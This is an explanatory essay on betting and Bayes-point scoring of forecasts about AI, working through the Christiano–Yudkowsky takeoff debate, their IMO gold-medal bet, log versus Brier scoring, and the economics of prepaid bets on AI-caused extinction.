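# Betting on catastrophe and scoring disagreements between worldviews with Bayes points

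## What does it mean to bet on a worldview?

A worldview is a general picture of how the world works, broad enough to yield probabilities for many different events. People with different worldviews can argue for years without either side changing its mind. One old remedy is to bet. Each person gives a probability for a future event, stakes money or reputation on it, and waits for the outcome. This works well enough for elections and football, but it is difficult when people disagree about whether or how the world will end, because the event that would settle the bet comes last and may leave no one alive to collect.

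Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky left an unusually full record of struggling with this problem in the autumn of 2021, when they argued, mostly on the chat service Discord, about how AI would develop in the years before it overtakes people. Both work on AI alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to do what their makers intend. Christiano had worked on it at OpenAI and had just founded the Alignment Research Center. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the transcripts. Both took seriously the chance that AI would end in disaster, but they disagreed about how the world would look beforehand.

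### Two pictures of the years before

Christiano expects AI to become useful by small steps, in one industry after another, with investment rising as it does. He argues that when a problem is worth a lot of money, many people work on it and find the easy improvements early, which makes it hard for a small team to leap far ahead. Big leaps happen mostly where few people have tried. By the same reasoning, if some AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another AI could have done it in a month, and would have got there first. His 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* made this view testable by predicting that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, against the 3 or 4 percent that Christiano quoted as normal in 2021, so it would be easy to notice.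 He gave about a 30 percent chance that the one-year doubling would come without the slower one before it, and a 10 to 20 percent chance to the more abrupt kind of world Yudkowsky imagines. His prediction is about how growth speeds up, and he does not think a gradual takeoff is necessarily safe.

Yudkowsky mainly expects the economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until everyone on Earth dies within a few seconds. He has two largely separate reasons. First, small changes in a design can make enormous differences in what it does. If each fission in a nuclear pile sets off 0.999 further fissions on average, the reaction dies out, and if it sets off 1.001, the reaction runs away, though an engineer could hardly tell the two piles apart. Similarly, chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain but have come nowhere near reaching the Moon. Second, he thinks the economy fails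 to use most of what clever technology offers. An AI that could build cheap houses, for example, would still face the laws that stop people building houses. He therefore expects world output to stay near its trend until some AI is strong enough to bypass human institutions altogether. That AI might well be an odd prototype developed outside the big investments, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was.

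### Why they turned to bets

The argument began in September, when Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* almost line by line. He charged that it persuaded the same sort of people who had accepted the economist Robin Hanson's case for smooth progress in 2008. Three AI systems, he said, had since taken them by surprise: AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016; GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model; and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

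Christiano thought Yudkowsky's claim that reality keeps surprising people who reason as Christiano does was nonsense, and he objected to its form as much as its content. If the claim were true, he argued, someone who reasons better should be able to say where the next surprise will come. He offered to bet on benchmark scores, wages, industry sizes, language model revenue, or any other quantity Yudkowsky chose. If they turned out to agree about everything before the catastrophe, that was fine with him, but then neither could cite a track record against the other.

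An example from the same debate shows why it helps to have such things in writing. Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given AlphaGo a 20 percent chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol. A reader later found that just before the match, the forecast was 65 percent on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open and 64 percent on Metaculus, and both had been fairly steady for weeks. Yudkowsky may have had another forecast in mind, but part of his case rested on how surprising AlphaGo had been, which is hard to remember accurately.

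Yudkowsky thought Christiano was turning to bets too soon, before they had located their disagreement, though he did not refuse to bet. He claimed to know little about the years before the end. On any question concrete enough to bet on, he expected them both to extend the trend line, as any competent forecaster would. Both would predict, for example, that Moore's law would continue over the next three years. Each also believed that the present world looked just as he would expect from his own view, so each kept waiting for the other to say something strange.

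Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, shows how awkward this was in practice. Christiano could sketch a forecast in which revenue started below $10 million a year and doubled annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved greatly within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He tentatively offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's smooth curve. Christiano doubted that this would work because a flop would surprise him no more than it would surprise Yudkowsky, so only a big jump in the product's value would distinguish their views.

 

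Both men had a point. Looking for bets ties an argument to predictions about what will happen, but it draws attention to whatever is easy to measure, which may not be what the two sides disagree about. Looking for the sources of a disagreement avoids that problem but may never end. Christiano later said he was unsure that betting was a good use of their time, and that he had pressed the challenge partly because he found Yudkowsky's reading of his essay condescending. Yudkowsky suggested a looser method, in which they would both talk off the cuff about the next three years of AI and somebody would check the transcript afterwards. If one of them gave the other's prediction a thumbs-up and it came true, it would not count in favor of either.

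### Odds, fair bets and Bayes' rule

The thumbs-up rule follows from simple arithmetic. A probability of 60 percent is the same as odds of 60 to 40, or 3 to 2. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens. To a person who gives the event a 60 percent chance, the ticket is worth 60 cents. Buying it at that price is a fair bet, meaning that on average the buyer expects neither to gain nor to lose.

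Suppose Ann's worldview implies a 60 percent chance of the event and Ben's implies 30 percent. Ben sells Ann the ticket for 45 cents. Each expects to make 15 cents on average, because Ann thinks the ticket is worth 60 cents and Ben thinks it is worth 30. Both would expect a profit at any price between 30 and 60 cents. They can trade because they disagree. If both thought the chance was 60 percent, no price would let both expect a profit.

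An onlooker who wants to know whose worldview to trust needs Bayes' rule, which tells a person how far to shift between two hypotheses on seeing new evidence:

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability Ann gave to what happened ÷ probability Ben gave to it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If the onlooker starts at even odds, 1 to 1, and the event happens, the ratio is 60 ÷ 30 and the odds become 2 to 1 in Ann's favour. If one of the two views must be right, Ann's now has a probability of two thirds. If the event doesn't happen, the ratio is 40 ÷ 70 and the same onlooker's odds become 7 to 4 in Ben's favour. An onlooker who began at 4 to 1 for Ben would still favour him by 2 to 1 after the event. When Ann and Ben give the same probability, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so neither gets credit for the prediction. Christiano and Yudkowsky called this credit "Bayes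 points", which are convenient to count in bits, on a logarithmic scale.

The rule only compares the views being scored, so Ann can beat Ben by a wide margin even if both are badly wrong about the world. Someone who had given the event 95 percent would have gained points on both of them.

### Money, confidence and evidence

A bet can move money from one person to another, reveal how confident they are, and supply evidence about which of them is right. These functions are distinct, though people tend to confuse them. The price of Ann's ticket determined how much she won, but the evidence depended only on her probability and Ben's. If Ben had sold it for 31 cents, Ann would have won 69 cents instead of 55, and the onlooker's odds would still have moved to 2 to 1.

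The trade also doesn't reveal those probabilities. By paying 45 cents, Ann shows at most that she thinks the event is more than 45 percent likely, and Ben shows that he thinks it is less likely than that. Their numbers could be 46 and 44, in which case the onlooker would learn almost nothing from the outcome. A bet provides evidence about the worldviews only if both people state their probabilities in advance and there is some reason to think those probabilities came from the worldviews. Christiano liked betting on numbers because two people will nearly always differ on a number, but he granted that the difference might only show who knew more about the subject.

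Betting money adds another complication, because a dollar is not worth the same in every future. Christiano said that if they were betting dollars instead of Bayes points, he would weigh each possible world by what money was worth in it. He had backed his view with money. In November 2021 he said that his AI investments were about 90 percent of his net worth and that his whole portfolio, with borrowing, was roughly twice his net worth. Those investments make sense for someone who expects AI companies to grow for years before anything drastic happens. They are much weaker evidence of how likely he thought a sudden end was, because the shares would be worthless to everyone in that future.

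Catastrophe makes all of this worse. Suppose Ann buys a ticket that pays $1 if everyone dies next year. It is worth nothing to her at 1 percent and nothing at 99 percent, because she will not be there to cash it. So no money can usefully change hands on those terms, and the price she would pay reveals nothing about what she believes. Her refusal to buy reveals nothing either. Ben, meanwhile, could sell such tickets all day without risking a cent he would ever miss, and look very sure of himself. (Paying Ann up front, and having her repay more if the world survives, gets round part of this.)

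The possible outcomes also differ in how much evidence they provide. Suppose Ann gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance each year and Ben gives it 1 percent. A catastrophe would favour Ann's view by 5 to 1, but no observer would be left to update on it. A year without one favours Ben's view by only 99 to 95, so ten such years in a row would move an observer from even odds to only about 3 to 2 for Ben.

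Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into the same asymmetry when they tried to bet on economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in a single year at some point before doom, and Yudkowsky thought that would be hard to achieve. Christiano would win as soon as the growth came, and until then his prediction would stay open. Yudkowsky could not win until the world ended, at which point, Christiano observed, he would "already have all the epistemic credit" he needed. They agreed to hold off until they found a way for Yudkowsky to come out ahead earlier, which meant finding events well before the end on which their predictions differed. Yudkowsky could see "some tiny utility" in being declared right six months beforehand, while Christiano said he cared about those six months a lot.

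## What is a Bayes point and how is it calculated?

Ann gave an event 60 percent and Ben gave it 30 percent, so when it happened, the onlooker's odds doubled in Ann's favour. Each doubling is one bit. The score for any prediction, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the winner's probability for what happened to the loser's, so a ratio of 4 gives 2 bits and a ratio of 8 gives 3.

### From odds to bits

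If Ann and Ben predict many events, the onlooker has to multiply the odds by one likelihood ratio after another. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so Bayes' rule becomes a running total:

log odds afterwards = log odds before + log(ratio for event 1) + log(ratio for event 2) + ...

On this scale, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit, whatever the onlooker's prior odds, as Arbital's online guide *Bayes' rule* explains.

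The sum works only if each probability takes account of the earlier results. Suppose Ann and Ben each give a probability of rain for Saturday and for Sunday. If it rains on Saturday, both will probably raise their probabilities for Sunday, and the onlooker should score the revised ones. Otherwise, if one storm brings rain on both days, the forecaster who thought it more likely gets credit for it twice.

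Alan Turing used this arithmetic for codebreaking in the Second World War. His wartime paper *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, which went online in 2015, explains it with the example of a man who may have died of heart failure. The odds start at 4 to 1 against. Turing then considers three facts, including that the man died in bed and that his father died of heart failure. He supposes that these facts are 2.67, 2.4 and 10 times as likely if the man died of heart failure as if he didn't. Together they multiply the odds by 64, to 16 to 1 in favour. In bits, the odds start at −2, gain 1.42, 1.26 and 3.32, and end at +4. Someone who started at 100 to 1 against would end up less convinced, but could still agree that the evidence was worth 6 bits.

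I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, spent much of his career promoting this quantity under the name "weight of evidence". In *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Good credits the phrase to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used it in 1878, and says Turing didn't know of Peirce's paper. Likelihood ratios go back further, to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777, according to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (Etz and Wagenmakers, 2015).

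Turing took his logarithms to base 10 and called the unit a ban, after Banbury, the town where his team's score sheets were printed. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, and a bit is about three decibans. I. J. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that a person could feel.

Good's later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, sets three requirements for a measure of evidence. Such a measure should depend only on how probable each hypothesis made the observed event, it should determine a person's final belief when combined with their starting belief, and it should add up across separate pieces of evidence. Only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio meets all three, apart from the choice of unit. A rise in percentage points does not meet them, because the same evidence moves different starting beliefs by different amounts. A likelihood ratio of 3 to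 1 raises a belief from 50 percent to 75, from 75 to 90, and from 90 to about 96. Counting percentage points would equate a rise from 50 to 75 percent with a rise from 75 percent to certainty, or from 90 percent to an impossible 115.

### Log scores and Brier scores

A forecaster can also keep score alone. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster put on what happened, so Ann's 60 percent scores −0.74 and Ben's 30 percent scores −1.74. The difference of 1 is Ann's lead in bits. The difference in scores always equals the lead, because subtracting one logarithm from another gives the logarithm of the ratio. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) states the same identity for whole sequences of events, where the difference between two total log scores is Good's weight of evidence. Ann can publish her scores now, and anyone who answered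 the same questions can work out later how many bits ahead of or behind her they are.

Many forecasting contests instead use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. Under either rule, forecasters expect to do best by giving their honest probabilities. The two rules always rank forecasters the same way on a single yes-or-no question, but they may rank them differently over several questions.

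Suppose two events both happen. Ann gave the first a probability of 80 percent and the second 1 percent, while Ben gave them 50 percent and 5 percent. Ann's squared errors are 0.04 and 0.98, which total 1.02. Ben's are 0.25 and 0.90, which total 1.15, so Ann has the better Brier score. But in bits, Ann gains 0.68 relative to Ben on the first event and loses 2.32 on the second. Ben finishes 1.64 bits ahead, and an onlooker who began with even odds between them should now favour him by about 3 to 1.

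The rules give different results because squared error depends on each probability's distance from the outcome, and 1 percent and 5 percent are almost equally far from a yes. Bayes' rule depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and Ben's was five times Ann's. People who argue about catastrophe often disagree in this range, so the Brier score can fail to reflect most of their disagreement.

The log score can also be harsh. A forecaster who gives 0 percent to something that happens gets a Brier score of 1 for that question, which is bad but recoverable, and a log score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. This penalty is fair to a hypothesis that ruled the event out, but less fair to a person who hastily rounded a small probability down to 0.

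Another reason to prefer the log score for comparing worldviews is that it limits the chance that a false view will build up a large lead over the true one. Suppose Ben's 30 percent is the true chance of the event. Ann's likelihood ratio over Ben is then 2 in 30 percent of cases and 40 ÷ 70 in 70 percent, which averages to exactly 1. Turing noticed that the expected factor in favour of a wrong hypothesis against the true one is always 1. It follows that a false view has at most one chance in ten of ever reaching a likelihood ratio of 10 to 1 over the true one, even if its supporters check after every event and stop when the ratio is most favourable. Polson and colleagues prove that among scores that reward honesty, only the log score gives evidence ratios with this protection.

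### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one concrete disagreement, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for students who have not yet started university. Contestants get six problems, worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours each. About 8 percent of them win gold.

In November 2021, in the discussion after their debate, a reader mentioned that Metaculus gave about an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky replied that his probability was at least 16 percent. Christiano started at 4 percent, then raised his estimate to 8 percent after going through ten years of past problems and finding that four correct answers out of six had been enough for gold in more years than he remembered.

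Christiano set out the terms in his February 2022 post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky would win if, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold under the contest's time limits. Christiano put the probability of this below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to revise his number because he suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if an AI succeeded. He thought it only fair for Yudkowsky to name a higher probability beforehand, so that Christiano would gain more if no AI succeeded. Yudkowsky didn't change his number, and Christiano scored the bet using 8 and 16 percent.

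| | An AI wins gold | No AI wins gold |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's log score (8%) | −3.64 | −0.12 |
| Yudkowsky's log score (16%) | −2.64 | −0.25 |
| Result | Yudkowsky gains 1 bit | Christiano gains 0.13 bit |

The numbers in the last column come from log2(0.92 ÷ 0.84). Christiano rounded the result to an eighth of a bit. It is about 0.4 decibans in Turing's units, a smaller amount than Good thought anyone could feel.

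Yudkowsky stood to gain about eight times as much as Christiano, which was fair because both of them thought Christiano would probably win. If Yudkowsky had said 67 percent and Christiano 33 percent, each would have stood to gain 1 bit, Yudkowsky from a yes and Christiano from a no.

Christiano was more confident in a separate prediction, giving less than a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those contests. He usually counted problem 6 as the hardest, with a rule for switching to problem 3 when the subjects of the two problems made it a better test. He thought gold was a noisy measure for machines because they might solve several easy or mechanical problems in a lucky year. Solving the hardest problem was closer to what he doubted AI could do. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for it, so neither of them could earn Bayes points from this prediction.

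Shortly before the 2025 results, Christiano explained how he would settle the bet "for my own epistemic accounting". He was commenting on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the prediction site Manifold whose outcome depended on whether he or Yudkowsky acknowledged a success. He would accept a credible public announcement as long as the system had kept to the time limits and solved enough problems completely.

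In July, Google DeepMind announced that Gemini Deep Think had solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. The contest's coordinators graded its answers, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. OpenAI also announced that month that three former medallists had given its experimental model the same score, according to the company's statement in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*. The Manifold market resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation, and Yudkowsky won his bit.

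Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, calls the result "not super clear cut" because neither system solved problem 6. The bet was about gold, though, so the score was clear enough. That year's contest was also consistent with Christiano's more confident prediction, but he gained nothing from it because nobody had bet against it.

The size of Yudkowsky's win depended on small decisions about the forecast and the wording. If Christiano had kept his first guess of 4 percent, Yudkowsky would have won 2 bits. Yudkowsky had originally spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025, which would allow attempts after the contest. Christiano later said he would probably have given a version like that 10 percent, which would have made Yudkowsky's win worth 0.68 bit.

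### How much could one bet show?

Before the outcome was known, an onlooker could have calculated how much evidence the bet was likely to provide. If 16 percent was the right probability, Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit in 16 percent of cases and lose 0.13 bit in the other 84 percent, for an average gain of about 0.05 bit. If 8 percent was right, Christiano would gain 0.13 bit in 92 percent of cases and lose 1 bit in the other 8 percent, for an average gain of about 0.04 bit.

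Turing made the same calculation to judge a codebreaking procedure before using it. He also observed that the average gain for the true hypothesis is never negative, so a bet like this one should help the better forecaster in the long run. Polson and colleagues show that the expected number of events needed to reach a target is roughly the target divided by the average gain per event. For a target of 10 to 1 odds, or 3.32 bits, that comes to about 67 independent bets like this one if 16 percent is right each time, and about 82 if 8 percent is right.

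Even then, luck could easily mislead the onlooker. Turing found that weights of evidence vary around their average by an amount Good called "disconcertingly large". For an average of 10 decibans, which is odds of 10 to 1, Turing's formula gives a standard deviation of about 9.5. If 16 percent were the correct probability for every one of 67 bets, Christiano would still have about a one in seven chance of being ahead at the end.

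Bigger disagreements are much more efficient. If one person says 75 percent and the other says 25, whoever is right gains about 0.8 bit per bet on average, and about four bets are enough to expect odds of 10 to 1. A reader had asked for a question of this kind. Yudkowsky answered that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he put at 75 percent and Christiano at 25. Christiano wished for a bigger portfolio of bets too, but this was the one they had. (How to total the results of a larger set raises problems of its own.)

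### Is one bit worth twice the trust?

Read most literally, Yudkowsky's bit means that people who used to trust the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Christiano's post originally described the stakes this way, and said that if Christiano won, he would get 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight.

These numbers follow if people stake credit using Kelly betting, a method of sizing bets so that a gambler's wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. In a shared pool, each gambler divides all their money among the outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky each have 100 points of credit. Yudkowsky puts 16 on yes and 84 on no, and Christiano puts 8 on yes and 92 on no. If the answer is yes, they split the 200 points in the ratio 16 to 8, which leaves Yudkowsky with 133 and Christiano with 67. If it is no, they split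 the points 84 to 92, which leaves Yudkowsky with 95 and Christiano with 105. A mixture of experts gives the same result. It takes a weighted average of several forecasters' probabilities, and after each event it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened.

One commenter on the post thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight was "far too strong", particularly as neither man had spent much effort on the question. The commenter proposed a factor of about 1.05 for a yes and 1.005 for a no, and would have liked to adjust for details such as whether the gold came in 2022 or 2025. Christiano largely agreed. He moved the sentence about weights into a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of his own thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose model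 of the world is right.

I find no fault in either man's arithmetic here.

A factor of 2 is right for comparing the two forecasts, 16 and 8 percent. The right factor for comparing the worldviews behind them would be only 1.05 if those worldviews, carefully worked through, would have given something like 12.3 and 11.7 percent, and the rest of the gap came from mood, memory and how long each man had looked at old contest problems.

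There is good evidence that much of the gap was of this kind. Yudkowsky first arrived at 16 percent by doubling someone else's forecast. Christiano moved from 4 to 8 percent within days, without any news about AI. He had competed in the IMO, and he later attributed his low first guesses partly to a habit of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are. The other reason he gave was that Yudkowsky had picked the question on which they differed most. He also suspected that wanting to stay consistent had kept his final number low. But he did not attribute the whole miss to these causes, because public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

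The bet also left most of their disagreement untested. Christiano's argument for smooth progress is about crowded, valuable fields, whereas theorem proving had little investment, little economic value, and hardly any trend to extrapolate. He said the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

Christiano thought a gold medal for an AI would be evidence about the world, whatever it implied about Yudkowsky. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, and his probability of a hard takeoff, meaning an abrupt one, from 30 to 50 percent. The first shift takes the odds from 1 to 3 up to 2 to 3, which is exactly 1 bit. The second is about 1.2 bits. Since he gave gold an 8 percent chance overall, the second shift implies that he thought gold had about a 13 percent chance in a world heading for a hard takeoff and about a 6 percent chance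 in any other. To be consistent, he would also have had to lower his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to about 28 percent if no AI won gold.

He added that he would change his view somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is roughly what happened.

Much of the evidence was also available before July 2025. DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard a year earlier, though with two to three days of computation, and the Manifold market stood at 45 percent shortly before the result. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that AI systems had already shown they could solve problems of about this difficulty. One commenter on OpenAI's announcement said the headline was no update for anyone paying attention, and another replied that the date and the company were still informative. Yudkowsky's bit is measured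 against what the two men said in 2022, so later changes in the market price don't reduce it. But an onlooker who had been shifting credit to him since the silver medal should not award the whole bit again for the gold.

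## How can anyone bet on the end of the world?

The Olympiad bet had a date, a public result and two people alive to settle it. A bet on the end of the world can also have a date, but if the world ends, nobody is left to see the result or pay the winner. Ann's ticket on everyone's death was therefore worthless to her, however likely she thought the end was.

A prepaid bet reverses the order of payment. Ben, who expects the world to survive, pays Ann, who expects it to end. If the world still exists on an agreed date, she pays him back a larger sum. If Ann is right, she has at least had the money to spend in the time left. The economist Garett Jones described the scheme in 2012, and readers in an online discussion of it, *Betting on bad futures*, quickly raised most of the objections still made today.

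### Three prepaid bets

In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Under the written terms, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on its surface. The claim and the debt both pass to heirs. Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately destroys the world with an AI under human control. He could not collect in that case or if the world ended for any other reason, so he would have offered the same odds on an end from any cause.

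In 2024, Vasco Grilo made a much larger bet with Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI. Grilo, a donor who had come to favour animal welfare over reducing extinction risk, put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. Colbourn expected AI with general human abilities within five years and thought it had about a 90 percent chance of leading to doom. Grilo paid €10,000 directly to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation he chooses.

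Colbourn still wanted an opponent who dismissed the danger altogether, and found one in Caplan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid Colbourn $250 upfront against a later repayment of $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same terms and deadline as Yudkowsky's bet. None of the three bets has come due yet.

### What probability makes the bet fair?

A dollar in 2030 is worth less than a dollar in 2017, even after inflation, because the 2017 dollar could have earned interest. If the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is 2 percent, $1 grows to $1.29 in 13 years, so a dollar due in 13 years is worth 1 ÷ 1.29, or about 77 cents, today. Call that discount factor d, and let p be the probability that the world ends first. The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky is worth nothing to either side when

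100 = (1 − p) × 200 × d

With d at 0.77, the break-even probability p is about 35 percent. Someone who thinks doom is less likely than that should want Caplan's side of the bet, and someone who thinks it is more likely should want Yudkowsky's. The same calculation gives higher break-even probabilities for the other two bets.

| Bet | Paid now and owed later | Length | Break-even probability at 2% interest | Equivalent risk per year |
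|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 for $200 | 13 years | 35% | 3% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 for €20,000 | 3.7 years | 46% | about 15% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 for $500 | under 4 years | 46% | about 15% |

Colbourn's terms are far harder on the pessimist than Yudkowsky's were. Caplan was pleased to double his money in under four years instead of about thirteen. He added that believers in AI doom should take the opposite view, since AI had advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

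The first bet is very sensitive to the interest rate. At 5.5 percent, $100 invested doubles in 13 years, so the break-even probability falls to about zero. Caplan therefore described his side as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but vastly more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

The formula assumes that the alternative to betting is to spend the $100 today, but Caplan was comparing the bet with an investment. At 2 percent a year, $100 would grow to $129 by 2030, while the bet pays $200. Both are worthless if the world ends. So anyone who would otherwise invest the money, and who trusts Yudkowsky to pay, should prefer the bet whether they put p, the chance of doom, at 1 percent or 90 percent.

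### Is a prepaid bet just a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner raised this objection in a comment on Caplan's announcement, asking whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. He acknowledged that a public bet also puts two well-known people on record, but thought it was otherwise just a loan.

Yudkowsky had met the objection before, when he proposed a market in which people who expected an early apocalypse would receive, say, an ounce of gold a year for ten years and then pay back two ounces a year for the next ten. Robin Hanson replied that such a market would only reproduce ordinary interest rates, which mix people's beliefs about the future with their preferences about when to have things. Yudkowsky eventually agreed with him.

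The trouble is clearest when Ann and Ben face different interest rates. Suppose Ben can earn 2 percent on his savings and Ann has to pay 8 percent to borrow, both after inflation. Over 13 years, $100 grows to $129 at Ben's rate and $272 at Ann's. If Ann promises to repay $200 for Ben's $100, he earns more than he would by saving and she pays less than she would on a loan. Both should accept the bet even if they agree exactly about the chance of doom.

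Tougher odds do not help. If Ben demands more than $272, Ann should borrow from a bank instead, since doom would also cancel that debt. If she offers less than $129, Ben should buy the bond. Between those limits, the terms reflect bargaining and credit. Joshua Fox, in *Bets on an Extreme Future*, describes a bet with Hanson, on a different question about AI, in which the loser pays whatever $3,000 in a stock index fund has grown to by then. The bettors therefore don't have to guess future returns, and a prepaid bet could do the same. But Ben would still compare the bet with investing in the fund, and Ann would compare it with taking out a loan.

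Caplan turns the loan argument against the pessimists. He has never met one who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously. This is less obvious than he suggests, because someone who would lend or borrow at 2 percent in a safe world, but has to pay 8 percent, gains from a 13-year loan only if the chance of doom within that time is above about 52 percent. A person who thinks the chance is 30 percent, which would alarm most people, should not take the loan. Even at 60 percent, the borrower has a 40 percent chance of being alive in 2030 with a large debt and the money already spent, and each extra dollar of spending tends to bring less pleasure. Pessimists can also reasonably plan for the worlds in which they survive, because that is where their plans matter. Caplan's point is stronger against someone who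 has good credit and claims to be nearly certain of doom within a few years.

Colbourn had assets but lacked good credit and a stable income, and a bank had refused him a mortgage on his property. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10 percent, but the rate could rise, and a fall in prices could force him to sell. So borrowing from a bank is not always an alternative to such a bet. But a bet that depends on one side's difficulty getting a loan is an odd way to measure beliefs about the end of the world.

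### Will the pessimist pay?

Ben also has to worry about getting his money back. A person who expects the world to end has little reason to save money to repay him, and one reader of Jones's proposal thought that believing in doom next year was a reason not to lend to someone. Ben loses his money whether the borrower defaults or the world ends, so a default has the same effect on his calculation as doom. If Caplan thought there was a 35 percent chance that Yudkowsky would not pay, the expected repayment would fall to about $129, and the bet would be no better for Caplan than a bond at 2 percent.

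Grilo did this sum before paying. He assumed he could earn 5 percent a year in shares, so he needed at least 60 percent of the promised repayment to come out ahead, and he expected 90 percent. Colbourn was giving the money to a cause, which suggested to Grilo that he would honour the debt. Ann might also die of ordinary causes. A reader of Fox's essay pointed out that a personal bet on extinction before 2040 is a bet that either humanity or the bettor will be gone by then, so it matters that Yudkowsky's and Colbourn's terms both bind their heirs.

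Collateral would protect Ben, but it can remove the benefit to Ann. If she receives $100 but has to lock away $200 to guarantee repayment, she has $100 less to spend before the end than if she had never bet. Yudkowsky raised this problem about Colbourn's bet. A donor who wants to help PauseAI now and already has the money to repay the debt could donate some of that money instead.

A house is better collateral than cash, because Ann can go on living in it. Colbourn considered using his own house, but he heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court would probably not enforce the contract. Ann could also repay from future earnings, with a year's grace after the deadline, but Ben then risks her being out of work or declaring bankruptcy. Colbourn said he would rather rely on his public reputation, which he valued more than the sums at stake.

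### Small stakes and public signals

The sum in Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet was trivial for both men, as one commenter complained. Yudkowsky said the bet began partly as a joke. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one against AlphaGo and one against Donald Trump, while Caplan kept winning, so he decided to exploit Caplan's luck by getting him to bet on the survival of the world. He warned that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part.

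An older and even smaller bet may reveal more about how deadly Yudkowsky thought superintelligent AI would be, which a bet with a 2030 deadline hardly tests. Another commenter recalled paying him $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned and the world survives. No ordinary loan costs a hundred times the sum borrowed, and at 5.5 percent interest a debt would take 86 years to grow that much. If Yudkowsky meant the odds seriously, and leaving interest aside, he gave less than a 1 percent chance to such an AI appearing and people living through it. But a low chance of such an AI ever appearing would justify the same odds, and $10 gave him little reason to think hard about them.

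Colbourn's €10,000 was a serious sum, and he had offered to go as high as $250,000. He expected to lose a little money, since his median date for extinction fell just after the deadline. He said his main motive was to show how worried he was and to make people who were sure of their safety put up money too. He also thought PauseAI could do much more good with €10,000 in 2024 than with about twice as much in 2027, since the money might help prevent the disaster.

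A €10,000 loan at 10 percent interest would have cost Colbourn about €14,200 to repay by the end of 2027. If everyone survives, the bet will cost him €20,000 before inflation, so he will have paid nearly €6,000 extra to signal his view publicly. At 15 percent interest, the difference would be about €3,300. The announcement drew a long discussion and several offers from people who wanted to bet against him, which a private loan would not have done.

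This is reasonable evidence that he was sincere but poor evidence of his exact probability, because someone who values the publicity highly would accept the same terms whether their probability was 20 percent or 60. One critic thought it slightly harmful to present a bet as a statement of belief when publicity makes up for the bettor's financial loss, since onlookers then learn less from everybody's bets. Colbourn's stated probabilities are more informative than his terms, and he could have published them for free, though fewer people would have read them.

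### Betting on a rescue

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen suggested another way round the problem: a pessimist should bet on policies that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centres. Ann then wins money if the moratorium passes, in which case she expects to live to use it, and if it fails she loses money she probably would not have needed for long.

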